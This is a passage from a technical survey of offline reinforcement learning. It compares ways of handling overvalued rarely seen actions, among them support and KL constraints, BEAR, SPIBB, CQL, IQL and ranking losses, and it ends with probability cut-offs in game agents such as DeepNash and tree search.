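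Lowering α to 2 raises the first of these figures to 94%, but at that value the policy in the earlier example took the overvalued rare action 96% of the time. A fixed α must work in both kinds of state, while a support constraint with a minimum probability handles both correctly.

Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty when the best actions are rare in the logs. A weak penalty lets the policy choose overvalued actions outside the data, and a strong one makes it imitate the common, worse actions. They keep a weak penalty on the policy and use a density threshold to decide which value estimates to lower.

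*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) states that a learned policy with a finite KL divergence from the behaviour policy never leaves the behaviour policy's support, but that a policy can stay within the support and still have an arbitrarily large divergence. For example, always choosing an action that the behaviour policy takes one time in a million gives a divergence of 13.8.

The other proposition concerns the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Unless the support covers every action, a limit on this distance, however small, still allows some policy that takes actions outside the support. If every recorded driver passed an obstacle by steering at least 0.30 to the right, a policy that steers 0.29 may be only 0.01 away from the recorded behaviour and still hit the obstacle.

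The guarantee for KL is weaker in practice because an imitation network usually gives every action a probability above zero. The estimated support therefore includes every action, and the estimated divergence stays finite even when the policy chooses actions that nobody took.

### BEAR and the dispute over support

Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR to apply their theorem about support to continuous actions. The policy maximises the lowest of several value estimates, subject to a limit of 0.05 on its average distance from the data. BEAR measures this distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of sampled actions, one from the learned policy and one representing the data. The squared MMD adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the average distance exceeds the limit, the algorithm increases the weight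 of the penalty on distance, and otherwise reduces it.

BEAR deliberately uses only four or five samples per state. In simulations with so few samples, Kumar and colleagues found that MMD was similar whether they compared a policy with the behaviour distribution or with a uniform distribution over the same support. MMD therefore depends mainly on where the actions lie and much less on how common they are. An overvalued action far from all the sampled data would raise the MMD sharply, but BEAR limits the average MMD over all states. If the MMD were 1 in 4% of states and close to 0 in the rest, the average would be about 0.04, and the policy could take extreme actions in those 4% without exceeding the limit.

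On medium-quality data, BEAR outperformed both BCQ and unconstrained TD3 by large margins, and it also learned from completely random data. Replacing MMD with a KL penalty worsened the results on medium-quality data, even after hand-tuning. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about why BEAR works. In their implementation, the penalty weight kept rising during training, which implied that the policy almost never stayed within the limit. BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty, and a fixed penalty did slightly better. KL and Wasserstein penalties performed about as well as MMD when each was tuned separately, and distances designed to match support brought no clear benefit. They warn that KL had looked worse than it was because its settings were copied from the MMD version.

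Sampling noise may help explain why the policy missed the limit. Suppose the learned policy is identical to the behaviour policy, and pairs of sampled actions have an average similarity of 0.8, where identical actions score 1. With five samples from each policy, the squared MMD still averages 2 × (1 − 0.8)/5 = 0.08, because the formula includes each sample's similarity to itself. The result depends on how the program measures similarity, but even a policy that imitates perfectly could be unable to meet a limit of 0.05.

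The two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues think that the noise in their logs varied the states the robots reached but produced little variety in the actions taken in any one state. In such data, distribution matching and support matching impose nearly the same constraint. They expect the difference between the two to matter more in problems with fewer states, where each state has many recorded choices. Their results are good evidence that tuning matters more than the choice of distance on typical robot logs, but they do not cover the nearly random data for which Kumar and colleagues made their argument.

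### Following the behaviour policy where counts are low

SPIBB, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* by Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), decides where the policy may change by counting the examples of each action in each state. Every action with fewer examples than a minimum set by the designer keeps exactly the probability it has under the behaviour policy. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough examples.

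If the minimum is 50 examples and the log contains 700 of action A in some state, 290 of B and 10 of C, then C keeps its probability of 0.01. Whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value receives the other 0.99. In the earlier example, an overvalued action with too few examples would keep its probability of 0.001 whatever its estimate. That estimate is 20 above the common action's value, so it would raise the next state's average value by only 0.02.

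SPIBB accounts directly for a lack of data, which a probability threshold can miss. If the minimum is 50 examples per action, for instance, no action can meet it in a state visited only 30 times, so the policy repeats the recorded behaviour there.

The rule also preserves mistakes. If C is a serious mistake that the recorded players made once in 100 visits, the new policy will keep making it equally often, while a threshold would remove it. SPIBB also needs counts, and when states rarely recur, a program can obtain them only by grouping similar states. It needs to know the behaviour policy too, and it performed poorly in the tests of joint filters described earlier when it had to estimate that policy from a few examples. Kumar and colleagues add that SPIBB was not tested on control problems with many dimensions.

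### Limits on the number of departures

Penalties and thresholds usually apply the same rule at every step. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, instead limit how many decisions in an episode may depart from the behaviour policy. Their algorithm, BCOL, learns values Q(s,b,a) that also depend on the remaining budget b. If b is above 0, the next state's value is the larger of these two quantities:

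- max Q(s′,b − 1,a′), the value of making the best available choice and spending one departure
- E[Q(s′,b,a′)] under the behaviour policy, the value of following the recorded behaviour and saving the budget

If the remaining budget b is 0, the target can use only the second option, the value under the behaviour policy. Any chain of targets therefore contains at most as many maxima as the initial budget. When the agent acts, it makes the same comparison at each step, using an imitation policy in place of the unknown behaviour policy.

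The budget limits the number of mistakes but does not prevent any particular one. In the worked example, departing appears to earn 30 and following the recorded behaviour about 10, so an agent with one departure left would use it on the overvalued action unless a later departure appeared to gain even more. Planning uses the budget where the apparent gains are largest, and some of these will be the largest errors. But if each of 1,000 states contained an overvalued action that lost the agent 40 points, an unrestricted agent could lose 40,000 points, while one with a budget of ten could lose at most 400 through its departures.

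Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor tested BCOL on 15 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Nine of the tasks involve walking or running, and six are mazes. The version of BCOL based on SAC had a total score of 1,142.0, compared with 1,070.4 for IQL, 1,065.9 for CQL and 840.2 for TD3+BC. A version based on TD3 scored 873.3, so changing the underlying algorithm affected the score by more than the SAC version's lead over IQL.

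With a single departure per episode, the SAC version did about as well as some recent methods on the walking and running tasks, and with ten departures in 1,000 steps it did better than most. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these tasks mostly reward imitation. When they assigned the same number of departures to random steps, the results were worse. Both the planning during training and the comparison during use contributed to the score.

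### Moving between kinds of constraint

Recent work treats the choice between imitation, distribution matching and support matching as a continuous setting. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive a policy of the form

π(a|s) ∝ β(a|s)ᶜ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

At c = 1, this is the KL-penalised policy. At c = 0, the behaviour probabilities no longer affect the choice among actions within the support, so the formula gives a pure support constraint. As c grows, the policy increasingly favours the most common recorded actions. For the two actions in the worked example, with α = 5, the setting has a large effect:

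| Exponent c | Kind of constraint | Probability of the overvalued rare action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Support only | 98% |
| 1 | KL penalty | 5.7% |
| 2 | Closer to imitation | 0.007% |

A support constraint without a minimum probability gives the weakest protection against overestimating rarely seen actions, because an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability 0.001 is still inside the support. A probability threshold excludes this action only if the threshold is high enough, such as 0.1.

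Their algorithm, ACPO, adjusts c during training, increasing it when the average log-probability of the policy's actions under an imitation network falls below a target and otherwise reducing it. In Han and colleagues' experiments, c often rose early, when value estimates were least reliable, and fell later. The designer must still choose the target and α. The table gives total scores from their comparison. NeoRL2 is a newer benchmark of seven tasks with delays and limited data, inspired by areas such as industrial control and healthcare. DTQL uses a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise.

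| Method | D4RL walking and running (9 tasks) | D4RL mazes (6 tasks) | NeoRL2 (7 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ | 602.0 | 142.8 | not included |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 | 448.6 |
| IQL | 692.6 | 382.5 | not included |
| DTQL | 798.3 | 444.8 | not included |
| ACPO | 802.7 | 432.0 | 512.2 |

ACPO and DTQL score nearly the same on D4RL. The NeoRL2 result is more informative, because ACPO led the strongest baseline by 63.6 points and had the best score on four of the seven tasks. However, each task had only three training runs, and scores varied considerably between them. That baseline was TD3+BC, which was then five years old and had scored almost nothing in the largest D4RL mazes, where the agent must combine parts of different recorded runs.

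ACPO's performance also depends on the choice of imitation network. When Han and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian model with a variational autoencoder, performance dropped noticeably on two of nine datasets. On those two, the autoencoder assigned too high a probability to actions that they had deliberately moved away from the data.

### Flow policies that stay within the support

A flow policy can avoid estimating a boundary. It starts from a random point, called noise, and moves it in small steps to an action, using a network that calculates each step from the state and the current point. Imitation training teaches the network to turn noise into actions like the recorded ones. Flows can represent several separate groups of actions. Chae and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data with four clusters. A flow reproduced the clusters well, while a variational autoencoder produced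 a noticeable number of points outside them.

ReFORM draws the noise for its imitation flow from a ball of fixed radius. It then trains a second flow to generate noise that leads to actions with high estimated values. ReFORM removes the outward part of any step that would carry the noise out of the ball. Every action is therefore one the imitation flow could have produced, and the method needs no penalty weight.

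Zhang and colleagues tested ReFORM on 40 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated movement and object manipulation. Some datasets came from an expert and others from a noisy, very poor policy. The baselines were three other methods with flow or diffusion policies, including FQL, which penalises the Wasserstein distance from an imitation flow. ReFORM used the same settings throughout and had the best overall distribution of scores on both kinds of data. On the noisy data, FQL scored well below ReFORM when it used its tuned penalty weight, and came second when it used a tenth of that weight. A penalty even stronger than the tuned one prevented the policy from improving much, as expected from the argument about nearly random data. With unbounded noise, ReFORM learned nothing on the task where the team tested this change.

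The restriction still allows overvalued rare actions. With noise drawn uniformly from the ball, a group of actions that the imitation flow produces with probability 0.001 comes from 0.1% of the ball's volume, and the second flow can direct all its noise there. ReFORM can also produce any unfamiliar actions that the imitation flow produces by mistake, and it learns more slowly than penalised methods when the data come from an expert.

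In *LASER*, a follow-up from October 2026, Zhang, So and colleagues examine what goes wrong inside the support. They trained a policy to steer around a wall, with bounded noise as the only constraint. The policy settled on a narrow false peak in the value estimates, and the agent got stuck at the wall. Their algorithm, also called LASER, therefore rewards the policy for varying the noise it chooses. For fixed value estimates, the best policy gives each point in the ball a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the estimated value of the resulting action.

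This is another form of the soft penalty. If uniform noise reproduces the behaviour policy, weighting the noise by exp(Q/α) gives action probabilities proportional to β(a|s) exp(Q/α), which is the KL-penalised policy from the worked example. LASER uses α = 0.1 for every task. At that setting, the action with probability 0.001 becomes the preferred one once its estimate exceeds the common action's by 0.68 in the value network's units. The protection against a large isolated error is therefore weak, and the benefit probably comes more from smoothing the value estimates during training.

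Across 40 combinations of OGBench task and dataset, LASER outperformed six flow-based baselines overall, including ReFORM, FQL and two versions of a method that applies a KL penalty to flow policies. Its success rate was at least 95% of the best method's in 34 of the 40 combinations, and it succeeded every time in 13. On the task used to test different values of α, those between 0.05 and 0.2 gave similar results, but performance on the expert data fell at α = 0.033. Like ReFORM, LASER can still take unfamiliar actions if its imitation flow generates them.

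## Correcting the values instead of filtering the actions

A policy constraint limits how often an agent acts on an inflated value, but it doesn't correct the value network. Other methods change how that network is trained, either by pushing down the values of unfamiliar actions or by keeping those actions out of the training targets.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CQL, which adds a penalty to the usual loss. Averaged over the recorded states, the loss is

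α × (average Q(s,a) for actions from μ − average Q(s,a) for recorded actions) + ½ × (Q(s,a) − target)²

Here μ is a policy that favours actions with high estimates, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the network overvalues an action that nobody took, μ selects it often and the penalty lowers its value. The two averages cancel for actions that μ selects about as often as the recorded players did.

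When a program can list the actions, a widely used version of the penalty is

α × (log Σ exp Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a))

where a is the recorded action and the sum runs over all actions a′. This is the cross-entropy loss of an imitation network whose raw scores are the action values. CQL therefore trains a single network both to predict returns and to rank actions by how often people chose them, and a larger α gives more weight to the ranking.

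In a table of values with fixed targets, the loss is lowest when

Q(s,a) = T(s,a) − α[p(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

T(s,a) is the average target for the action, and p(a|s) is the probability an imitation network would assign to it if the network's raw scores were the values Q. Suppose, as in the earlier KL-penalty example, that a common action has probability 0.90 and value 10, a rare one has probability 0.001 and an inflated value of 30, and the other actions' values are too low to matter.

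| α | Value of the common action | Value of the rare action | Greedy choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | Rare |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 20.0 | Rare |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 | Common |
| 1 | 9.9 | 6.2 | Common |

Like a probability threshold, the formula uses an action's share of the log and does not account for the number of results. With α = 1, the rare action loses 23.8 points whether its share of 0.001 comes from one lucky result or from 1,000 results showing that it is worth 30.

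### What CQL's lower bound covers

Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, CQL's estimated value for the learned policy, averaged over the policy's actions, is with high probability no higher than the true value in every recorded state. The necessary α shrinks as data accumulate, and with 100 times as many visits to each state it can be a tenth as large.

The guarantee covers the policy's average value, not the value of each action. CQL may overestimate actions that are common in the log, because the penalty includes a term that raises the values of recorded actions. Without that term, the bound would hold for every action, but the estimates would be lower than necessary. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that the behaviour policy has a nonzero probability of taking every action. If an action was never taken, there are no recorded results to counteract the penalty, which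 can keep lowering the action's value for as long as training continues.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the penalty can also lower the values of good actions and raise those of bad ones. In the earlier log, novices chose A on 95% of visits and experts chose B on the other 5%. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 20. If the learned policy has discovered B and takes it 95% of the time, an update with α = 1 lowers B's value by 0.95/0.05 − 1 = 18 points, to 2, and raises A's to 10.9. The policy then moves back to A. A threshold of 0.1 would also lead the policy to choose A, because it would remove B.

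### How much pessimism is too much

In 2020, CQL often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods, and on several logs of human decisions it was the only method to beat simple imitation. Later work has mostly tried to make CQL less pessimistic.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Imagination-Limited Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CQL's average values on simulated robots fell well below the highest returns in the data. Their method trains a model of the environment to predict the reward and next state for an unfamiliar action, and uses these predictions to calculate an imagined value for the action. It then caps this value at the value of the best supported action, apart from a small adjustable offset. If the best supported action is worth 20, an imagined value of 12 stays at 12, while 40 becomes 20. An unfamiliar action can therefore at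 most roughly tie with the best familiar one. This makes the greedy choice similar to that of a support mask, but the network no longer has to represent extremely low values.

Kim and Oh combined CQL's penalty with multi-step targets, which move values towards those of the behaviour policy. Over 15 simulated walking and running tasks, their method scored 1,252.1 in total, compared with 1,010.2 for CQL and 1,033.1 for IQL. It was also less sensitive than CQL to the choice of α. When CQL agents continued training online, a larger α caused a more severe initial drop in performance.

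The penalty that keeps a policy closest to the data may not give the best performance. Lin and colleagues trained CQL agents to move two cubes, using different values of α. They again measured the share of actions outside the region that contains about 95% of an imitation policy's actions. This share was lowest at α = 2, but the agent succeeded most often at α = 10. Raising α further reduced success without bringing the actions closer to the data.

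A designer who tuned α offline by checking how well the policy stayed within the data would therefore have chosen the wrong setting. Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty lowers all values and makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart. That could explain the decline at high α, but not why α = 10 did better than α = 2. The experiment covered one task, used one random seed for evaluation and compared actions only in a two-dimensional projection, so the exact best α may not be reliable.

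### Lowering only unsupported values

Mao and colleagues designed supported value regularisation (SVR) to lower the values of unrecorded actions without changing those of recorded ones. For each action, the penalty is the squared distance between its value and the lowest possible value. SVR averages this penalty over all actions, then subtracts the part that comes from recorded actions.

Suppose there are three actions with recorded probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and penalties of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Sampling the actions equally gives an average penalty of (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3. The program then weights each recorded action by 1/3 divided by its recorded probability, which gives

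0.8 × (1/3)/0.8 × x₁ + 0.2 × (1/3)/0.2 × x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/3

The difference is x₃/3, so only the unrecorded action's value falls. The program needs an imitation network for the weights, but only for recorded state-action pairs, whereas a threshold also needs reliable probabilities for actions that nobody took.

Mao and colleagues proved that, when values are stored in a table, SVR improves the policy at every step until it reaches the best policy within the support. They tested this in a small maze with 10,000 random moves, after removing every move to the right in one corner. SVR found the best route that the remaining moves allowed. CQL avoided overestimation but never settled on a good route. On a log from a partly trained Hopper agent, SVR scored 103.5, compared with 53.0 for CQL and 66.2 for IQL. The differences were smaller on expert data, where SVR scored 111.1, CQL 96.5 and IQL 109.4.

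SVR offers little protection against rarely recorded actions because it counts an action as supported after a single appearance. The correction for such actions is also noisy. An action with probability 0.001 appears about once in 1,000 visits, and that one appearance, with a weight of 333, has to cancel the penalty from all the visits. If the imitation network estimates the probability as 0.002 instead, half of the penalty remains and lowers the action's value.

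### Taking the lowest of several estimates

An ensemble is a group of value networks with different starting weights. The program uses their lowest estimate, or another low one, on the assumption that their estimates differ most where data are scarce. IQL, for example, uses the lower of two estimates.

Mao and colleagues object that an ensemble provides no training signal for unrecorded actions unless the loss includes a further penalty. Without one, its protection depends on how much the networks happen to disagree. Suppose five Skat networks estimate Null Ouvert on an ordinary hand at +32.2 on average, and their estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the five then averages 20.6, which is still above the 9.6 for clubs and far above the true value of −85.1. Bringing that average below 9.6 would take about 50 networks. As with double Q-learning, the networks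 share the error because they learned from the same well-chosen hands.

### Implicit Q-learning

If every target uses only recorded actions, inflated values for unrecorded actions cannot spread. The simplest such target is r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action recorded at s′. Training on this target estimates the values of the behaviour policy, so poor recorded decisions lower the value of every state that leads to them.

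Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, use an expectile to get closer to the value of the best recorded action. An expectile is a kind of average that gives different weights to values above and below it. IQL trains a second network, V(s), to estimate the value of a state by minimising

|κ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| × (Q(s,a) − V(s))²

The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Errors therefore have weight κ (τ in the paper) when the action's value is above V(s) and 1 − κ when it is below. At κ = 0.5, V(s) is the mean value of the recorded actions, and as κ approaches 1, V(s) approaches their highest value.

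Suppose that in some state people take an action worth 0 in 90% of cases and one worth 20 in the other 10%. With κ = 0.9, the two sides balance when 0.1 × 0.9 × (20 − V) = 0.9 × 0.1 × V, which gives V = 10.

| κ | V if 10% take the better action | V if 1% take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

If the agent can go either to this state or to one that is certainly worth 5, it should choose this state and take the better action. With the behaviour policy's values, or with IQL at κ = 0.7, it would go to the other state instead. With κ = 0.9, it chooses correctly if the better action's share is 10%, but not if it is 1%. In this example, V is halfway between the two actions' values when the better action's share is 1 − κ, so the expectile works like a soft frequency threshold in the target. It also limits the effect of a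 rare recorded action whose value is wrong.

IQL then trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′) with an ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues separate the two steps because an expectile taken over outcomes would give too much weight to lucky ones. With κ = 0.9, a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal probability would be valued at 9 instead of its mean, 5. The squared error averages over chance outcomes, so the expectile applies only to the choice of action. IQL still overestimates an action whose only result in the log was a lucky one.

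In practice, designers cannot simply set κ close to 1. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high expectile reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on IQL, gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

IQL's training never corrects the outputs for unrecorded actions, so a greedy choice over all actions would still be unsafe. Kostrikov and colleagues instead fit a policy to the recorded actions, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with Q(s,a) − V(s). If the fit is exact, this produces the same kind of policy as a KL penalty. That policy gives unrecorded actions no probability, but it may still favour a rare recorded action whose estimated value is much too high.

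### One greedy step and a ranking loss

Gulcehre and colleagues train networks to estimate the behaviour policy's values, and select actions greedily only when the trained networks are used. They call this approach behaviour value estimation (BVE). It improves on the behaviour policy once, while Q-learning makes a new improvement at every update.

Gulcehre and colleagues proved that one policy improvement is enough to reach an optimal policy in deterministic environments with finite episodes, no discounting and only two possible final scores, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes gets the higher score wherever that is possible. Any action that can still lead to the higher score then has a higher value than one that cannot, so a greedy agent with exact values never moves to a state from which it must fail. In a grid example outside these conditions, one improvement raised the value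 of the starting square from −9.5 under a random policy to 42.16, compared with 42.36 under the best possible policy.

These results assume correct values for every action. With a real log, however, BVE's greedy step still relies on extrapolated values, as the unfiltered Skat program does.

Gulcehre and colleagues therefore added a ranking loss, which gives the outputs for other actions a training signal:

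Σ max(Q(s,aᵢ) − Q(s,a) + ν, 0)²

The sum runs over every action aᵢ except the recorded action a, and the margin ν was 0.05 on Atari. If the recorded action has a value of 1.00 and two others have values of 0.90 and 1.20, the first alternative adds nothing to the loss because its value is more than 0.05 lower. The second adds (1.20 − 1.00 + 0.05)² = 0.0625, so training lowers its value and raises that of the recorded action.

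On its own, this loss tends to favour frequent actions over good ones. Suppose people chose A on 90% of visits to a state and B on 10%. Each entry for A adds to the loss unless A's value is 0.05 above B's, and each entry for B adds to it unless B's value is 0.05 above A's. The total loss is lowest when A's value is 0.04 above B's, regardless of how well the two actions turn out.

To counter this, Gulcehre and colleagues multiply each entry's ranking loss by

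exp((return − average return)/0.5)

where the return runs from that state to the end of the recorded episode. Entries from successful episodes then count for more. If B's episodes return 2 points more than A's, each entry for B has e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of an entry for A, and the ranking loss now favours B. The weights reduce the bias towards frequent actions without eliminating it. In this example, B needs an advantage of more than 1.1 points to rank above A, and if its share were 1%, it would need more than 2.3. The weights also reward lucky episodes, because they depend on what happened and not on what was likely.

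### Results on shrinking datasets

Gulcehre and colleagues compared four methods on nine Atari games: Double DQN, Double DQN with the ranking loss, BVE, and BVE with the ranking loss, which they call R-BVE. They trained each on the full logs and on progressively smaller samples. To measure overestimation, they let the trained agents play 100 episodes and averaged

max(Q − G, 0)²

where Q is the network's estimate and G is the discounted return that the agent then received. An underestimate counts as 0, and an estimate that is 10 too high counts as much as 100 estimates that are each 1 too high. This is a more direct test than the warfarin comparison described earlier, because G comes from the agent's own play.

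Double DQN overestimated values severely, and more so on smaller datasets. It uses separate networks to reduce maximisation bias, so Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that extrapolation was the main cause. Adding the ranking loss helped, but Double DQN still overestimated by many orders of magnitude more on small datasets. BVE had much smaller errors at every dataset size, and R-BVE had the smallest.

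The measure somewhat favours BVE. BVE estimates the returns of the recorded policy, while G comes from the agent's improved policy, which should do better. That improvement could hide part of the overestimation. The scores, which do not have this problem, were similar for BVE and Double DQN on the full logs, but BVE scored considerably better when data were scarce.

On the full logs, the ranking loss improved scores more than the change from Q-learning to BVE did. Gulcehre and colleagues then tested R-BVE on 37 other games without further tuning, and its median score was higher than those of CQL, BCQ and the other offline methods. They note that these logs contain enough data for networks to extrapolate reasonably well to many unrecorded actions.

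Coverage mattered in another experiment, a navigation task in a three-dimensional environment. Pure imitation beat every offline reinforcement learning method when the data came from an expert. When 25% of the actions in that data were random, imitation did much worse, while R-BVE did about as well as imitation had on the clean data. R-BVE could learn the values of the random actions from their results, whereas imitation could only copy them.

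### Ranking losses for agents that practise later

An agent that later learns online can correct some overestimates by acting on them, but pessimistic values may keep it from trying better actions. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, argue that CQL is poorly suited to such agents because it favours all recorded actions, including those from failed attempts, over others. An earlier method, Cal-QL, stops lowering a value once it falls to the reference policy's value. This prevents extremely low values but keeps the general preference for recorded actions.

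RankQ instead creates alternatives to each recorded action. For an action from a successful attempt, it creates four: a copy with a small amount of random noise, a copy with twice as much noise, a completely random action, and an action from another state. The loss favours the successful action over all four alternatives, and less noisy versions over noisier ones. It ranks an action from a failed attempt only above a random action. For each pair, the loss is log(1 + exp(Q_worse − Q_better)), which is 0.69 if the values are equal and 0.13 if the better action's value is 2 higher.

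Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a robot-control model that receives camera images and written instructions. Each agent trained on 200 of the model's own attempts at a simulated task and then continued training over 800 more attempts.

| Task | Success before training | RankQ | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrot onto a plate | 73.5% | 93.0% | 83.5% |
| Stacking cubes | 24.0% | 94.0% | 29.7% |
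| Spoon into a bowl | 20.5% | 80.0% | 39.3% |

When Choi and Xu changed CQL to learn only from successful attempts, it stayed close to the starting success rate on cube stacking. So the ordering of the alternatives seems to matter as well as the focus on success. Leaving out the actions borrowed from other states caused a large drop, but leaving out the random ones made little difference.

The advantage was much smaller with more data. On a real robot, after training with 800 initial attempts and much more simulated practice, an early version of RankQ stacked the cubes in 64 of 72 trials and Cal-QL in 61. The fully trained version of RankQ did worse than the early one, succeeding in 61, partly because it had learned to drop the cube from a height, which worked better in the simulator than on the robot.

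RankQ also cannot always replace pessimism when no online practice will follow. On a simulated pen-turning task, it succeeded 5% of the time after offline training, compared with 75% for Cal-QL, and reached 96.9% only after practising online. Its ranking assumes that actions closer to a successful one are usually better. This assumption can fail when good actions form separate groups, as when drivers can pass an obstacle on either side.

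### Comparison with a probability threshold

In the Skat program, Null Ouvert on an ordinary hand has a true value of −85.1 but an estimated value of +32.2. The table shows each method's expected effect on this error.

| Method | What it must estimate besides action values | Effect on the estimate for Null Ouvert | What it leaves wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on the final choice | Imitation probabilities for all actions | None, but the program cannot choose it | The inflated value; it also excludes rare good actions |
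| CQL | Nothing, if it can list the actions | Lowers it, with no fixed floor | Rare good actions may rank too low |
| SVR | Imitation probabilities for recorded actions | Moves it towards the lowest possible score | Errors for rarely recorded actions |
| Ensemble | Values from several networks | Lowers it if the networks disagree | Errors that the networks share |
| BVE | Nothing | None, and a greedy program may choose it | All values of unrecorded actions |
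| IQL | State values and a fitted policy | None, but the fitted policy should rarely choose it | All values of unrecorded actions |
| Weighted ranking loss | The average return, for the weights | Moves it below the recorded choice | Some bias towards frequent actions |

None of these methods can recover the true value of −85.1, because the log contains no results for Null Ouvert on such hands. CQL, SVR and the ranking loss can make a greedy choice safer, but the values they assign to unfamiliar actions are not predictions of what those actions would return. A threshold on the final choice is also easier to adjust than CQL's α or IQL's κ, because changing it doesn't require retraining the value network.

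A filter and better values can also work together. Lin and colleagues tested choosing among actions proposed by an imitation policy. Across six environments, the average success rate was about 61.5% with plain Q-learning's values and 68.5% with IQL's. IQL did better in four environments and plain Q-learning in two, so the way the values were learned still mattered even though the imitation policy proposed every action.

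## Similar cut-offs in self-play game agents and language models

Programs outside offline learning also discard actions whose probability is too low. Some do this because their scores for rare actions are unreliable, as in Skat. Others choose actions at random, and the cut-off is only meant to keep them from drawing a bad one.

### Leftover blunders in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player commands 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. Predictable moves give information away, so good play involves some randomness. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, which learned a randomised policy by playing against itself, without data from human games. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong players on an online server.

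DeepNash's network gives every legal move, even a clear blunder, a probability above zero. A game can last 2,000 moves, or 1,000 for each player. If the program had a 0.1% chance of blundering on each turn, it would blunder at least once in 63% of games of that length. An opponent who knew this could make harmless waiting moves until the program blundered.

DeepNash therefore adjusts the probabilities in two steps. It first drops every move below 0.03 and rescales the rest to sum to 1, unless this would leave no moves. Then, starting with the likeliest move, it rounds each probability up to a multiple of 1/16 and stops when the total reaches 1. Here is an example with five moves:

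| Stage | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's policy | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| After the threshold | 0.485 | 0.303 | 0.172 | 0.040 | 0 |
| After rounding | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold removes E, and the rounding also removes D, although its probability was above 0.03.

This is an absolute threshold like the one in Skat, but it does not address inflated values. The probabilities come from DeepNash's own policy, which it learned by trying moves and seeing the results. A low probability therefore usually means that a move did badly, whereas in a log of human games it means only that people seldom made the move. DeepNash also draws at random from the remaining moves instead of taking the one with the highest value. If its threshold were too high, its play would become predictable and easier to exploit.

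Perolat and colleagues also use the threshold in a fine-tuning stage of training, so that the value estimates describe a policy without the unlikely blunders. Some obvious mistakes still had probabilities above the threshold. In a separate check, the program looks two moves ahead and makes an optimistic estimate of each move's value. It removes any move whose estimate is more than 0.05 below the value of the current position. This is the reverse of the method in Skat, which uses probabilities to guard against bad value estimates. The check affected fewer than 1.5% of turns in the matches against people, and it did not significantly improve results against a version of DeepNash without it.

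Self-play can also produce a cut-off that nobody set. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) fine-tuned a chess network that plays without looking ahead, penalising it for abandoning moves that its original version considered likely. Accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but the network did not learn to solve any puzzle where the original had given the right move a probability below about 0.05. This kind of training learns only from moves the program plays, and it rarely played these. That is a likelier explanation than the penalty, which did not forbid them.

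### Moves that a tree search has not visited

Many game programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by adding future positions to a tree and evaluating each with a network. The search usually ends before it has visited every legal move. Programs such as AlphaZero often choose moves in proportion to their number of visits, so an unvisited move automatically has probability zero. Some later programs instead calculate a policy from the values:

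π(a|s) ∝ p(a|s) exp(cQ(s,a))

Here p is the network's policy before the search, and c grows with the number of visits. This formula needs a value for every move, including those the search never visited. A method called Gumbel MCTS supplies a guess:

v = (v₀ + Nq̄)/(1 + N)

Here, v₀ is the network's estimate for the current position, N is the total number of visits, and q̄ is the average value of the visited moves, weighted by p. Every unvisited move gets the same guess.

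Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use these guesses during the search but not when their program chooses a move. Their algorithm, PMCTS, follows many paths through the tree at once so a graphics processor can evaluate them together. When the search ends, PMCTS sets the probability of every unvisited move to zero and rescales the rest.

Suppose the search has visited two moves, A and B, and the network's original policy gives the other 30 moves a probability of 0.01 each. With v₀ = 0.1 and c = 5, the results are:

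| Move | Original probability | Value | Policy with guesses | Policy on visited moves only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.3 | 81.1% | 98.8% |
| B | 0.20 | −0.4 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
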